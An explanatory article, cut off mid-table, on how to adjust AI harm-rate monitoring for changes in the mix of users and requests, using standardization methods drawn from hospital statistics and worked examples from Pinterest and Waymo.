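# Risk-adjusted monitoring of AI harm rates when the mix of users and requests changes

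## Why a rising harm rate may not mean a worse model

Risk-adjusted monitoring tracks how often something goes wrong while allowing for how risky each case was at the start. Medical statisticians developed it for surgeons and hospitals, whose death rates depend on how ill the patients are as well as on how good the care is. Similarly, the share of a chatbot's answers that are harmful can rise because the chatbot has got worse at handling dangerous requests, or because people are sending it more of them. An operator who confuses the two will fix the wrong thing. The methods have been used in medicine for decades, but published applications to AI harm rates are still rare, and the case for using them there rests mostly on arithmetic and on the similarity between the two problems.

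### Terms and a formula

A *harm event* is one response, or one action by an AI agent, that counts as harmful under a fixed written policy. The policy must be fixed because if the operator expands it in March to cover reckless investment advice, the April count will go up even though neither the system nor its users have changed.

The *crude harm rate* is the number of harm events divided by the total number of requests, without adjusting for the kind of request. A *stratum* is a group of requests that the analyst treats as alike in risk, such as ordinary requests in English. The *case mix*, a term hospitals use for their mix of patients, is the share of traffic that comes from each stratum and each kind of user. The *baseline* is the period and system version against which the analyst compares later results.

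Suppose a service receives N requests in a month. Stratum k contains nₖ of them, and hₖ of those end in harm. The stratum's share of traffic is wₖ = nₖ/N and its own harm rate is rₖ = hₖ/nₖ. If every request belongs to exactly one stratum, the harm events simply add up, and the crude rate R is

R = (h₁ + h₂ + …)/N = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

The crude rate R is an average of the stratum rates r, weighted by the case mix w. R can change because the weights change, the stratum rates change, or both, and R alone is not enough to tell which. Only the stratum rates describe how the system treats a given kind of request, and they do so only to the extent that requests within a stratum are alike. For example, if attackers learn better tricks, the rate in the adversarial stratum will rise even if the model hasn't changed.

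### One chatbot, three months

A hypothetical chatbot receives 10 million requests a month, and its operator finds every harm event. At baseline, 90% of requests are ordinary ones in English, which lead to 1 harm event per 100,000 requests. Another 9% are ordinary requests in other languages, with a rate of 5 per 100,000. The last 1% are adversarial requests, which are written to make the system break its safety policy, with a rate of 200 per 100,000. Harm rates vary this way within any one deployment, though the sizes here are invented. The crude rate is 0.90 × 1 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.01 × 200 = 3.35 per 100,000, or 335 harm events a month, and 200 of those come from the 1% of requests that are adversarial.

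The table compares this baseline with two later months. Each cell gives a stratum's share of requests, its harm rate per 100,000 and the resulting number of harm events.

| Month | Ordinary, English | Ordinary, other languages | Adversarial | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% at 1: 90 harms | 9% at 5: 45 harms | 1% at 200: 200 harms | 335 harms, crude rate 3.35 |
| Riskier month | 80% at 1: 80 harms | 17% at 5: 85 harms | 3% at 200: 600 harms | 765 harms, crude rate 7.65 |
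| Masked month | 94.7% at 2: 189 harms | 5% at 10: 50 harms | 0.3% at 400: 120 harms | 359 harms, crude rate 3.59 |

The crude rate more than doubles in the riskier month, even though the chatbot handles every kind of request exactly as it did before. Nearly all of the increase comes from adversarial requests. Moving 2% of the traffic from ordinary English to adversarial requests adds 3.98 to the crude rate, while moving 8% from English to other languages adds 0.32.

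The masked month is the more worrying one. Every stratum rate has doubled, so an ordinary question in English is now twice as likely to get a harmful answer. But many attackers have left, and at the old rates the remaining traffic would have produced only about 180 harm events. At the doubled rates it produces 359, 24 more than at baseline. If harm events occur independently, a monthly count of 335 typically varies by about 18 (its square root) by chance, so the increase would not look unusual to an operator watching the crude rate. If the adversarial share had fallen slightly further, to 0.2%, with English requests taking up the difference, the crude rate would have dropped to 3.20 even though every stratum rate had doubled. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

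### How far the mix of AI traffic moves

The mix of requests to real services changes, sometimes within days. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), which tracks what people use Claude for, personal use accounts for around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Business correspondence and slide decks become less common at weekends, while emotional support, medical questions and investment advice become more common. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and two days later they had dropped sharply. An operator whose policy counts bad medical or financial advice as harm could therefore see a weekly cycle in its crude harm rate even if the model stayed the same.

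Changes over a few months are similar in size but have more varied causes. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) compared November 2025 with one week of February 2026 on Claude.ai, its chat service. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, personal use rose from 35% to 42%, and the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19%. Anthropic attributes this partly to students being on winter break, partly to an influx of casual users, and partly to programmers moving their work from the chat product to the developer interface. The February week also coincided with the release of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, so a comparison of crude harm rates between the two periods would have compared different models on different traffic.

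A product release can change what people ask for. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that requests involving images and other media had grown to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages since the company released a new image generator in April 2026. The release changed both the system and its case mix.

OpenAI's data also cover a longer stretch. The company has a language model classify a million consumer ChatGPT messages a month by topic and purpose. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all 24 spreadsheets of the October 2026 release for the trade site PPC Land. These are some of the changes between July 2024 and September 2026:

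| Share of consumer ChatGPT requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |

Users' languages and countries have shifted as well. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people who mainly write in a language other than English are now more than half of active users, and the fastest relative growth since July 2023 has been in Africa and Asia. Claude's use, by contrast, became more geographically concentrated over the winter. Anthropic found that the 20 countries with the heaviest use per person had increased their share of population-adjusted usage from 45% to 48%. Because these trends differ between companies,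 one company's figures are a poor guide to another's case mix.

These studies show that the w's change, but they are much weaker evidence about risk, because both companies sort requests by purpose and topic and neither classification has a category for attacks. OpenAI leaves out people who have deleted their accounts or withheld their data from training. Its analysis of how individual habits develop also leaves out banned users, who probably include many attackers. *Signals individual data*, OpenAI's page for the October release, covers only accounts that individuals manage, and excludes enterprise use and traffic from the coding agent Codex. The public data measure changes like the shift between languages well, but that shift hardly affected the crude rate in the hypothetical chatbot. They do not measure shifts towards attacks, which affected it a great deal.

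The measured shares of work and non-work requests depend on the method used. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised its monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million for the October release and restated the earlier months. OpenAI's 2025 usage paper had put non-work requests at 53% in June 2024 and above 70% a year later. The restated series begins at 48.4% in July 2024 and reaches only 67.8% by September 2026. An operator's case mix is also an estimate, and a revised classifier can immediately shift it by several percentage points.

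### Counts without a denominator

A company can at least divide its harm events by the number of requests in its logs, but outsiders usually can't, and much public discussion of AI harm relies on counts of incidents alone. If the hypothetical chatbot grew from 10 million to 12 million requests with its baseline mix and every harm rate unchanged, harm events would rise from 335 to 402. Someone who saw only the count would see a 20% increase in harm.

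*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how badly incident counts can mislead. It says a count mixes three things: how often harm occurs per unit of use, how much use there is, and how likely anyone is to notice and report an incident. The paper uses self-driving cars as its test case because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and to report their mileage each year. It treats these mandatory reports as the closest thing to ground truth and compares them with the AI Incident Database, a public, crowdsourced collection that draws on media reports.

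The team sorted each month into one of six phases, running from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", once from the database and once from California's records. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.062, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The monthly counts barely correlated (0.123). Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction produced no significant correlation either, so late reporting cannot be the main explanation.

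Some of this failure arises because the database contains so few incidents. It had no self-driving incidents in 54% of the months, which put those months in a phase that California's series never entered, so the two could not have agreed in them. The kappa therefore reflects the weakness of sparse, media-driven counts more than a weakness of counting in general.

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the raw number of incidents was flat, while incidents per million miles drifted downwards. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the recorded incidents were due to growing deployment rather than growing danger. The downward drift could easily have occurred by chance (p = 0.274), so it does not establish that the cars became safer. The flat count does not show whether safety changed either, because the same count is compatible with a falling, steady or rising risk per mile, depending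 on the miles driven.

Nobody records deepfake use the way miles driven are recorded for vehicles. The team built a substitute from the popularity of eight open-source tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, and used Google search data to adjust for public attention. Raw incident counts surged in 2023, but the adjusted series had already shifted in March 2022. The reliability of the earlier date depends on how well GitHub stars reflect use of the tools, which is hard to know.

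### Hospitals, and what a safety argument needs

Hospitals have long known how many patients they admit and how many die, but those numbers alone are not enough to compare the quality of their care. A referral centre that takes the most desperate cases from a whole region may have a higher crude death rate than a small hospital that sends those cases away, and still give better care. When New York State began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, around 1990, it adjusted them for how ill the patients were before the operation. This kind of adjustment involves estimating each patient's chance of dying from what doctors knew beforehand, adding up those chances, and comparing the total with the number of deaths that occurred. The same method can be applied to chatbot requests, provided that someone can estimate each request's risk of harm as well as cardiologists can estimate a patient's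 risk of dying.

The distinction matters most when a decision depends on a harm rate. A safety case is a structured set of claims and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Suppose the operator of the hypothetical chatbot has made a safety case that it is fit for release because it causes fewer than 5 harm events per 100,000 requests. That figure depends on two assumptions, one about how the model treats each kind of request and one about which requests will arrive. The harm rate exceeds the limit in the riskier month because the second assumption no longer holds. Rolling back to an earlier version of the model would not help, because the model has not changed. The operator needs better defences against attackers or a new safety case for its current traffic. The 765 harm events still happened, and whether to judge the operator on that total or on the model's performance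 is a separate choice.

In the masked month, the first premise fails. The model has become twice as dangerous for everyone who uses it, but the crude rate of 3.59 is well within the limit, so the argument as written gives no one a reason to investigate. If the attackers came back and the mix returned to baseline, the crude rate would be 6.70.

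## Stratification, direct standardization and indirect standardization

The simplest way to allow for a changing case mix is stratification, which means reporting each stratum's harm rate separately. In the hypothetical chatbot's riskier month, the three rates stay at their baseline values of 1, 5 and 200 per 100,000, while in the masked month all three double. By comparing these rates instead of the crude rate, an operator can see that the model was worse in the masked month.

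Three strata are easy to read, but the operator of a real service might want to separate 40 languages, 10 topics and 3 levels of attack, which makes 1,200 strata. Most of these would contain none of the baseline month's 335 harm events. Even with plenty of data, an operator who checks 40 strata against a 1-in-20 significance threshold should expect about two false alarms each time. Release decisions and alarms also tend to need a single number. Standardization combines the strata into one number while allowing for the mix, and its two main forms are direct and indirect.

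### Direct standardization

Direct standardization applies the current stratum rates to a fixed reference mix. The operator works out each stratum's current rate rₖ, multiplies it by that stratum's share of the reference mix, vₖ, and adds up the results:

directly standardized rate = v₁r₁ + v₂r₂ + …

This is the crude rate formula with the reference shares v in place of the current shares w. If the baseline mix is the reference, the riskier month's rate is 3.35 per 100,000, the same as at baseline, because no stratum rate has changed. The masked month's rate is 0.90 × 2 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 400 = 6.70, which is twice as high. These are the crude rates the operator would have seen if the baseline traffic had gone to the current system. Replaying stored requests through a new model measures the same thing by experiment.

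The choice of reference mix can determine which version has the lower standardized rate. Suppose a new version of the chatbot halves the adversarial rate to 100 but triples the rate for ordinary English requests to 3. At the baseline mix its standardized rate is 4.15, worse than the old version's 3.35. At the riskier month's mix it is 6.25, better than the old version's 7.65. Both results are correct, because the new version is better for a service where adversarial requests are common and worse for one where they are rare. Only the stratum rates show why the ranking changes with the mix.

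Direct standardization also needs a usable rate for every stratum in the reference mix. Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013), in *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, point out that a hospital with no patients in some category has no death rate to apply for it, and that a rate of 0% among five patients means very little. Hospital statisticians usually adjust for so many characteristics that they can't use the direct method.

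When harms are rare, direct standardization becomes unreliable well before a stratum is empty. Suppose a small deployment of the chatbot handles 1 million requests, of which 100 are adversarial. At baseline rates, those 100 would lead to 0.2 harm events, so the operator will most likely see none and record an adversarial rate of zero. If the other strata are at their baseline rates, the directly standardized rate is then 1.35 per 100,000. A single adversarial harm event would raise the adversarial rate to 1,000 per 100,000 and the standardized rate to 11.35, because the reference mix gives those 100 requests the weight of 10,000.

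### Indirect standardization

Indirect standardization keeps the current mix and replaces the rates. The operator takes the number of requests in each stratum this month, nₖ, and multiplies it by that stratum's baseline rate, bₖ. The total is the *expected harms*, the number of harm events this month's requests would have led to if the system had performed as it did at baseline. Dividing the observed harm events by the expected harms gives the *standardized harm ratio*:

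expected harms = n₁b₁ + n₂b₂ + …

standardized harm ratio = observed harm events / expected harms

A ratio of 1 means as many harm events as the same requests would have led to at baseline, and a ratio of 2 means twice as many. In the riskier month, the expected harms are 80 + 85 + 600 = 765 and the operator observes 765, so the ratio is 1.0. In the masked month, the expected harms are about 95 + 25 + 60 = 180 and the operator observes 359, so the ratio is 2.0.

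| | Baseline | Riskier month | Masked month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude rate per 100,000 | 3.35 | 7.65 | 3.59 |
| Directly standardized rate per 100,000 | 3.35 | 3.35 | 6.70 |
| Observed harm events | 335 | 765 | 359 |
| Expected harms | 335 | 765 | 180 |
| Standardized harm ratio | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The adjustment also makes the masked month much easier to detect. The rise in the raw count was small enough to be due to chance. After adjustment, the observed count is 179 above the expected 180, while the standard deviation from chance is only about 13.

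Both methods come from the study of death rates. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) traces them to the actuary Neison, who apparently worked out both over Christmas 1843. He was objecting to a comparison of English districts by average age at death, arguing that no two had the same mix of ages. In 1851 he applied the indirect method to heavy drinkers. He counted 357 deaths, compared with 110 expected at the general population's rates, a ratio of 3.25.

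The indirect method works much better with small strata. In the deployment with 100 adversarial requests, the expected harms are about 13.8, so one more harm event raises the ratio by only 0.07. The method needs only the total number of current harm events, so it also works when their strata are unknown. Keiding and Clayton describe a case from 1905, when statisticians wanted to study England's falling birth rate but the birth records did not give mothers' ages. The statisticians applied Sweden's age-specific birth rates to the women of England and compared the resulting total with the actual number of births. An operator who learns of harms through anonymous complaints can use the same approach, provided that the baseline rates came from better data and the complaints capture a steady share of the harm.

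The operator can also use a statistical model to predict each request's risk, instead of using one rate bₖ for each stratum, and add up the predicted risks in the same way.

### Splitting a change into rates and mix

Standardization shows whether performance changed, but an operator may also want to know how much of the movement in the crude rate came from the rates and how much from the mix. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way of splitting it in 1955. Using v and b for the baseline shares and rates, and w and r for the current ones, each stratum contributes two terms:

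rate part = sum of (rₖ − bₖ) × (vₖ + wₖ)/2

mix part = sum of (wₖ − vₖ) × (bₖ + rₖ)/2

The rate part multiplies each change in a rate by the stratum's average share, and the mix part multiplies each change in a share by the stratum's average rate. Together they add up exactly to the change in the crude rate. In the masked month, which went from 3.35 to 3.594, they are:

| Stratum | Rate part | Mix part |
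|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, English | +0.92 | +0.07 |
| Ordinary, other languages | +0.35 | −0.30 |
| Adversarial | +1.30 | −2.10 |
| Total | +2.57 | −2.33 |

The change of +0.244 per 100,000 is small because the rate and mix parts, each about ten times as large, nearly cancel out. In the riskier month, the rate part is zero, so the mix part accounts for the entire change of +4.30.

Kitagawa's formula averages, by convention, the effects from two possible orders of change. Changing the rates first, at the old mix, adds 3.35, and then changing the mix subtracts 3.11. Changing the mix first, at the old rates, subtracts 1.55, and then changing the rates adds 1.80. Only the total of the mix column has a clear meaning, because the terms for single strata can mislead. English, for example, has a mix term of +0.07 because its share grew, even though moving requests into English from riskier strata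 made the traffic safer.

The split is arithmetic and does not identify causes. The release also caused part of the mix change if attackers left because the new model refused them more often, but not if they left because a rival's model was easier to attack.

### Why two standardized harm ratios may not be comparable

The standardized harm ratio has a weakness that appears when deployments have different mixes of requests. Suppose two deployments use the same model. Its harm rate for ordinary requests has doubled from a baseline of 1 per 100,000 to 2 per 100,000, while its rate for adversarial requests has stayed at 200 per 100,000. Adversarial requests make up 0.1% of traffic in one deployment and 5% in the other.

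| | Quiet deployment | Attacked deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Observed harms per 100,000 requests | 2.198 | 11.90 |
| Expected harms per 100,000 requests | 1.199 | 10.95 |
| Standardized harm ratio | 1.83 | 1.09 |
| Directly standardized ratio, at 1% adversarial | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Anyone ranking the two by standardized harm ratio would conclude that the quiet deployment performs much worse, although both treat every kind of request identically. The reason becomes clear when the ratio is written in another way. If eₖ is the expected harms in stratum k and E is their total, then

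standardized harm ratio = (e₁/E) × (r₁/b₁) + (e₂/E) × (r₂/b₂) + …

The ratio is an average of the change in each stratum's rate, weighted by that stratum's share of expected harms. Ordinary requests account for 83% of expected harms in the quiet deployment and 9% in the attacked one, so the doubling of their harm rate raises the quiet deployment's ratio much more. *Direct risk standardisation* describes these weights as reflecting the local case mix. Each ratio is still correct for its own traffic, and the quiet deployment's users did suffer 83% more harm than they would have at baseline.

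The weights don't matter if every stratum's rate has changed by the same factor, because the weighted average then equals that factor. This is why both methods give exactly 2.0 for the masked month. Keiding and Clayton note that the statistician Udny Yule had explained the faults of comparing several indirectly standardized ratios by 1934, and they say the method rests on an implicit model. Before comparing two ratios, an operator should check that the stratum rates have changed roughly in proportion, at least in the strata that account for most of the expected harms.

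Pouw and colleagues give a starker example from hospitals. Two imaginary hospitals each admit 5,000 patients, and in both, 3% of urgent patients and 4% of the others die. At national rates, 6% of urgent patients and 2% of the others would die. The hospital with 20% urgent patients has 190 deaths against 140 expected, a ratio of 136 on the usual scale where 100 is average. The hospital with 80% urgent patients has 160 deaths against 260 expected, a ratio of 61. A single hospital's ratio can also shift over time because its mix of patients changes. Similarly, if the quiet deployment came under attack and its adversarial share rose from 0.1% to 5%, its ratio would fall from 1.83 to 1.09, and its operator might credit a fix that had no effect.

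The distortion was small in real hospital data. Pouw and colleagues recalculated the 2009 ratios of 61 Dutch hospitals as if each had the average share of urgent admissions. The ratios changed by between −2.6% and +5.5%, and every hospital stayed in the same category (better than expected, worse than expected or neither), even though the effect of urgency differed significantly between hospitals in 19 of the 50 diagnosis groups. But the urgent share ranged only from 38% to 76%, a factor of two. If adversarial shares differ between AI deployments by a factor of fifty, as in the invented pair, the Dutch result is little evidence that the distortion would be small.

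### The choice of strata

Everything so far assumes that the operator has grouped the requests correctly. Keiding and Clayton retell a warning from the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard, who in 1882 studied the 341 deaths among Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870. National death rates for men of the same ages gave an expected 301 deaths, which made medicine look like an unhealthy profession. But many doctors lived in Copenhagen, where death rates were higher. When Westergaard used separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, the expected number rose to 392 and the doctors looked healthier than average.

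The chatbot's operator could make the same mistake by stratifying on language alone. Suppose all the attacks are in English, so the operator counts them together with ordinary English requests. The combined stratum has a baseline rate of 3.19 per 100,000. The standardized harm ratio is 2.19 in the riskier month, when nothing was wrong with the model, and 1.10 in the masked month, when every rate had doubled. The unadjusted ratios are 2.28 and 1.07, so adjusting for language barely changes them. Westergaard advised dividing the data until further division no longer changed the result. With harms as rare as the chatbot's, an operator may have too few harm events to divide the data that far.

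### Pinterest: one sample for many groups

The running example also assumes that the operator finds every harm event. In practice, operators have to look for them, and a random sample of 10,000 requests from the baseline month would contain 0.3 harm events on average. Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has a working method for the similar problem of measuring *prevalence*, the share of views that go to content of a given kind, such as content that violates a policy. Prevalence describes what users see on a platform, not what an AI system outputs, but the same statistical methods apply.

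Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, describe how the company does it. Pinterest draws a sample in which each item has a known probability of selection, and it can make that probability higher for items that many people see or that a classifier scores as likely to belong to the category. A language model labels each sampled item 1 or 0, using a prompt that experts have checked. The estimate then corrects for the uneven sampling:

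estimated views in the category = sample average of (label × views / selection probability)

An item with ten times the usual chance of selection counts for a tenth as much, so the oversampling does not bias the result. Dividing the weighted count of harmful views by all views gives the prevalence. Analysts can also split the sample after it is drawn by country, age group or part of the app, and weight each group by its known traffic (post-stratification). One labelled sample can then provide both the overall rate and the stratum rates needed for standardization.

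If the operator drew half of a 10,000-request sample from the chatbot's adversarial stratum, the sample would contain about 10 adversarial harm events instead of 0.2. The operator would then give that stratum its true weight of 1%. The other half would still contain almost no harm events, so measuring the rates for ordinary requests would take a much larger sample or a good way to pick out the risky ones.

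Labelling separate samples for every product experiment would cost too much, so Pinterest added a shortcut in January 2026. It divides content into buckets by classifier score, for instance ten of equal width, and uses the daily labelled sample to estimate the prevalence pᵦ in each bucket across the whole platform. For any group of users, it then needs only cᵦ, the share of the group's views that fall in each bucket:

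estimated prevalence in the group = c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + …

This method calculates only the expected count used in indirect standardization, by applying fixed bucket rates to each group's own mix. It covers about 250 experimental groups a day without extra labelling. Because it has no observed count to compare with the expected one, it can't detect when a bucket becomes riskier in one group alone. If a chatbot's operator used this method with baseline rates and never refreshed them, the estimate for the masked month would be 1.80 per 100,000, while the true rate was 3.59. Pinterest keeps refreshing its bucket rates, which protects its estimates against changes that affect the whole platform.

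The company checks the shortcut against direct labelling. In roughly 300 audits, the shortcut's 95% confidence interval contained the directly labelled estimate 92% of the time. Coverage slightly below 95% is not a concern, because the directly labelled estimate also has sampling error. The audits can't detect labelling mistakes by the language model, because both methods depend on its labels.

The shortcut did less well in one experiment, which filtered out two kinds of content. The filters reduced prevalence by 19% and 24% according to direct labelling, and by 27% and 36% according to the shortcut. Sampling error could explain either gap, but the shortcut gave the larger reduction both times. Xu and colleagues write that all the shortcut's estimates fell within the direct method's confidence intervals, but they report one estimate of 0.87% where the interval was 0.91% to 1.11%.

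### Waymo: where the cars drive

The self-driving car company Waymo uses indirect standardization to compare its cars with human drivers. The baseline is human driving instead of an earlier version of the system, so a ratio of 1 would mean that Waymo's cars crash as often as human drivers do in the same places. Location matters because Waymo's taxis go where the customers are, often in dense areas where human drivers crash more.

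Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, all Waymo employees, set out the method in *Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024). They divided three US counties into map cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated the human crash rate in each cell from police reports and traffic estimates. They averaged those rates, weighting each cell by the miles Waymo had driven there. The result is the crash rate human drivers would have if they distributed their miles across the cells as Waymo did.

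In San Francisco, this raised the human benchmark for police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, a 38% increase. The benchmark rose 14% in the county around Phoenix and 21% in Los Angeles. The data on fatal crashes were too sparse to show a clear difference in any of the three areas.

Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a district with relatively few crashes, so the adjusted benchmark was initially below the city average. The benchmark rose above that average as the cars moved into the busier north-east. Using the unadjusted benchmark would have made Waymo's driving at first look safer than it was and later look less safe, even if it had not changed.

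Waymo now publishes the comparison regularly, with the mileage and human crash data for each cell, so that outsiders can repeat the calculation. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an adjusted human benchmark of 3.77, which gives a standardized ratio of 0.18, or 82% fewer crashes. Waymo also reports the difference as 841 fewer injury crashes, which is the expected number minus the observed number. According to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, this was the first time Waymo had expressed its results as crashes avoided.

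The location adjustment favours Waymo, but it accounts for little of the company's advantage. If the 38% increase for San Francisco still applied, removing it would reduce the advantage there from 90% to about 86%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) also reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

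Waymo's results for separate cities show why indirect ratios are poorly suited to ranking. Its cars have slightly more injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco than in Phoenix, 0.67 against 0.56. Yet their rate is 90% below the human benchmark in San Francisco and 71% below it in Phoenix, because the San Francisco benchmark is more than three times as high, 6.71 against 1.95.

The overall reduction also depends on the mix of cities. If Waymo had driven half of its San Francisco miles in Los Angeles instead, with each city's rates unchanged, the overall reduction would have been about 78% rather than 82%.

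Waymo's published benchmark does not adjust for time of day, because the traffic data behind it are annual averages. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of this adjustment in San Francisco, using traffic estimates from 2016. Waymo drove 40.5% of its miles there between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% for human drivers, and most kinds of crash are more common at those hours. Adjusting for time of day alone raised the benchmark by 7% for police-reported crashes and by 16% for crashes with an airbag deployment. Omitting the adjustment therefore probably makes Waymo look slightly worse than it should, at least in San Francisco. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues use a new source of mileage data to build human benchmarks for different hours and days in *Do time of day and day of week matter*.

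## Predicting the harm expected from each request

An operator with 1,200 strata needs 1,200 baseline rates, and a month with 335 harm events can't supply them. A *risk model* gets round this by assuming that each factor has its own effect on risk, whatever the other factors are. Hospital statisticians usually use logistic regression, which adds the effects up on a logarithmic scale:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

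Here p is the probability that a request ends in harm under baseline performance. Each x describes the request (1 if it is adversarial, for example, and 0 if not), each b is the weight of the corresponding x, and a sets the risk of a reference request, for which every x is 0. With 40 languages, 10 topics and 3 levels of attack, the model needs 51 numbers instead of one for each of the 1,200 combinations.

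When harm is rare, p/(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so each factor approximately multiplies the risk. In the hypothetical chatbot, an ordinary English request has a risk of 1 per 100,000, another language multiplies it by 5, and an attack multiplies it by 200. Even if all the baseline attacks were in English, the model would assign an attack in another language a risk of 1,000 per 100,000. If attacks work equally well in every language, that estimate is five times too high. The analyst can add a separate weight for the combination, but estimating it requires harm events from attacks in other languages.

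### Fitting the model

The fitting data are baseline requests, each with its inputs and a label for whether it ended in harm. Wang (2020) proved in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* that the precision of the weights depends on the number of harm events, not the number of requests. Ten million logged requests with 335 harms are therefore a small dataset for estimating the weights.

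Wang also proved that the analyst can discard most of the harmless requests with almost no loss of precision, provided that those left still far outnumber the harmful ones. Discarding them makes harm look too common, but adding the logarithm of the fraction kept to a corrects for this. If the chatbot's operator keeps all 335 harmful requests and 1 in 100 of the others, the correction is −4.6 and the standard error of the attack weight grows by only about 3%. Keeping 1 in 1,000 would increase the standard error by about 28%, because only 100 harmless attacks would remain to compare with 200 harmful ones. Duplicating the harmful requests, another common practice, adds no information and can make the estimates less precise.

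### Checking calibration

Expected harms are a sum of predicted probabilities, so the probabilities must be right on average as well as rank requests correctly. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) compare two British models of heart disease risk that ranked patients about equally well. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, one model would select 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, and the other, which overestimated risk, would select 206. In monitoring, a risk model that doubled every probability would halve every standardized harm ratio, so the masked month's ratio would fall from 2.0 to 1.0.

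The analyst should check calibration on baseline requests that were not used to fit the model, because a logistic model's average prediction always matches the observed rate in its own fitting data. The simplest check compares total predicted harms with total observed harms. The next check is the calibration slope, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too high for risky cases and too low for safe ones. One heart disease model, fitted to patients at 18 centres, had a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it on patients in Innsbruck. A full curve of observed against predicted risk shows more, but Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 events to draw one. They advise against the popular Hosmer–Lemeshow test because its p-value doesn't show how the predictions are wrong or by how much.

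A model can pass the overall check and still be wrong within segments. Suppose the chatbot's operator leaves language out of the model, so that it predicts 1.36 harm events per 100,000 for every ordinary request. For the baseline month, it predicts 123 harms from ordinary English requests, where 90 occurred, and 12 from those in other languages, where 45 occurred, so the two errors cancel out. In the riskier month, when the share of other languages nearly doubles, the model predicts 132 harms from ordinary requests and the operator observes 165, a 25% excess unrelated to the chatbot's performance.

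A risk model is meant to cope with a changing mix, so calibration within segments is essential. It is also harder to check than overall calibration, because each segment has fewer harm events. At 45 harm events a month, the other-languages segment would take more than four months to reach 200.

### Which inputs the model may use

A hospital's risk model should use the patient's condition on arrival, but not what went wrong during treatment. If the model counts an infection caught on the ward as a risk factor, the patient's expected risk of death rises and the hospital escapes blame for its own failure. To avoid this, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, used to ignore any diagnosis that was recorded only during the stay and could be a complication of care.

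Triche, Xin and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Present-on-Admission Indicators in Medicare Claims*, tested a more precise method that uses codes marking which conditions the patient already had on admission. They measured the models' C statistic, the probability that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived. With the codes, it rose from 0.728 to 0.774 for 491,366 heart attack admissions. About 27% of the larger group of hospitals moved to a different fifth of the ranking for heart attack deaths. The codes made almost no difference to the models for readmission.

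The same rule can sort the inputs for an AI system:

| Fixed before the system acts | Produced or shaped by the system |
|---|---|
| Language of the request | Length or content of the response |
| Task or topic | Whether the system refused |
| Tools the user asked for | Tools the agent went on to use |
| Age of the account and its earlier requests | Later turns in the conversation |

Using inputs from the right-hand column can hide a deterioration in the chatbot. Suppose that at baseline the chatbot refuses 90% of adversarial requests, that refusals are never harmful, and that 2% of its other answers are harmful. This gives the baseline rate of 200 harms per 100,000 adversarial requests. An update then lowers the refusal rate to 80%, which doubles the harm rate to 400 per 100,000. If the risk model includes refusal as an input, it assigns a 2% risk to each of the 20,000 requests per 100,000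 that the chatbot now answers. It therefore predicts 400 harms, and the standardized harm ratio stays at 1.0 despite the increase. Without that input, the model predicts 200 harms, and the ratio rises to 2.0. The operator should still track the refusal rate separately, because it shows how the chatbot got worse.

The best predictors of harm often use information about the model's own behaviour. *ForeSight* (2026) describes a method that reads a language model's internal state after the first token (a word or part of a word) of its answer and predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful. That could help an operator stop a harmful answer in time. If the prediction were used for risk adjustment, however, harm caused by the model's behaviour would be counted as expected, and the adjustment would remove what the operator wants to measure.

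Some inputs depend on both the user and the system. An account's past requests are mostly the user's doing, but its count of past harm events also rises when the system gets worse. If a language model reads the whole exchange to label a request as adversarial or not, a harmful answer may influence the label, so the model should read only the request. Adversarial intent itself comes before the response, but whether to adjust for it is a separate question.

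### How well a request predicts harm

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) studied 1,250 pairs of prompts and responses. Trained annotators wrote the prompts to cover four kinds of harm and four levels of severity: safe, low, medium and high. Each prompt went to either GPT-4 or GPT-5.1, with content filters off, and annotators rated the prompt and the response independently on the same scale. The table shows how often the response was harmful when the prompt was or wasn't harmful in the same way.

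| Kind of harm | After a harmful prompt | After a prompt without that harm |
|---|---|---|
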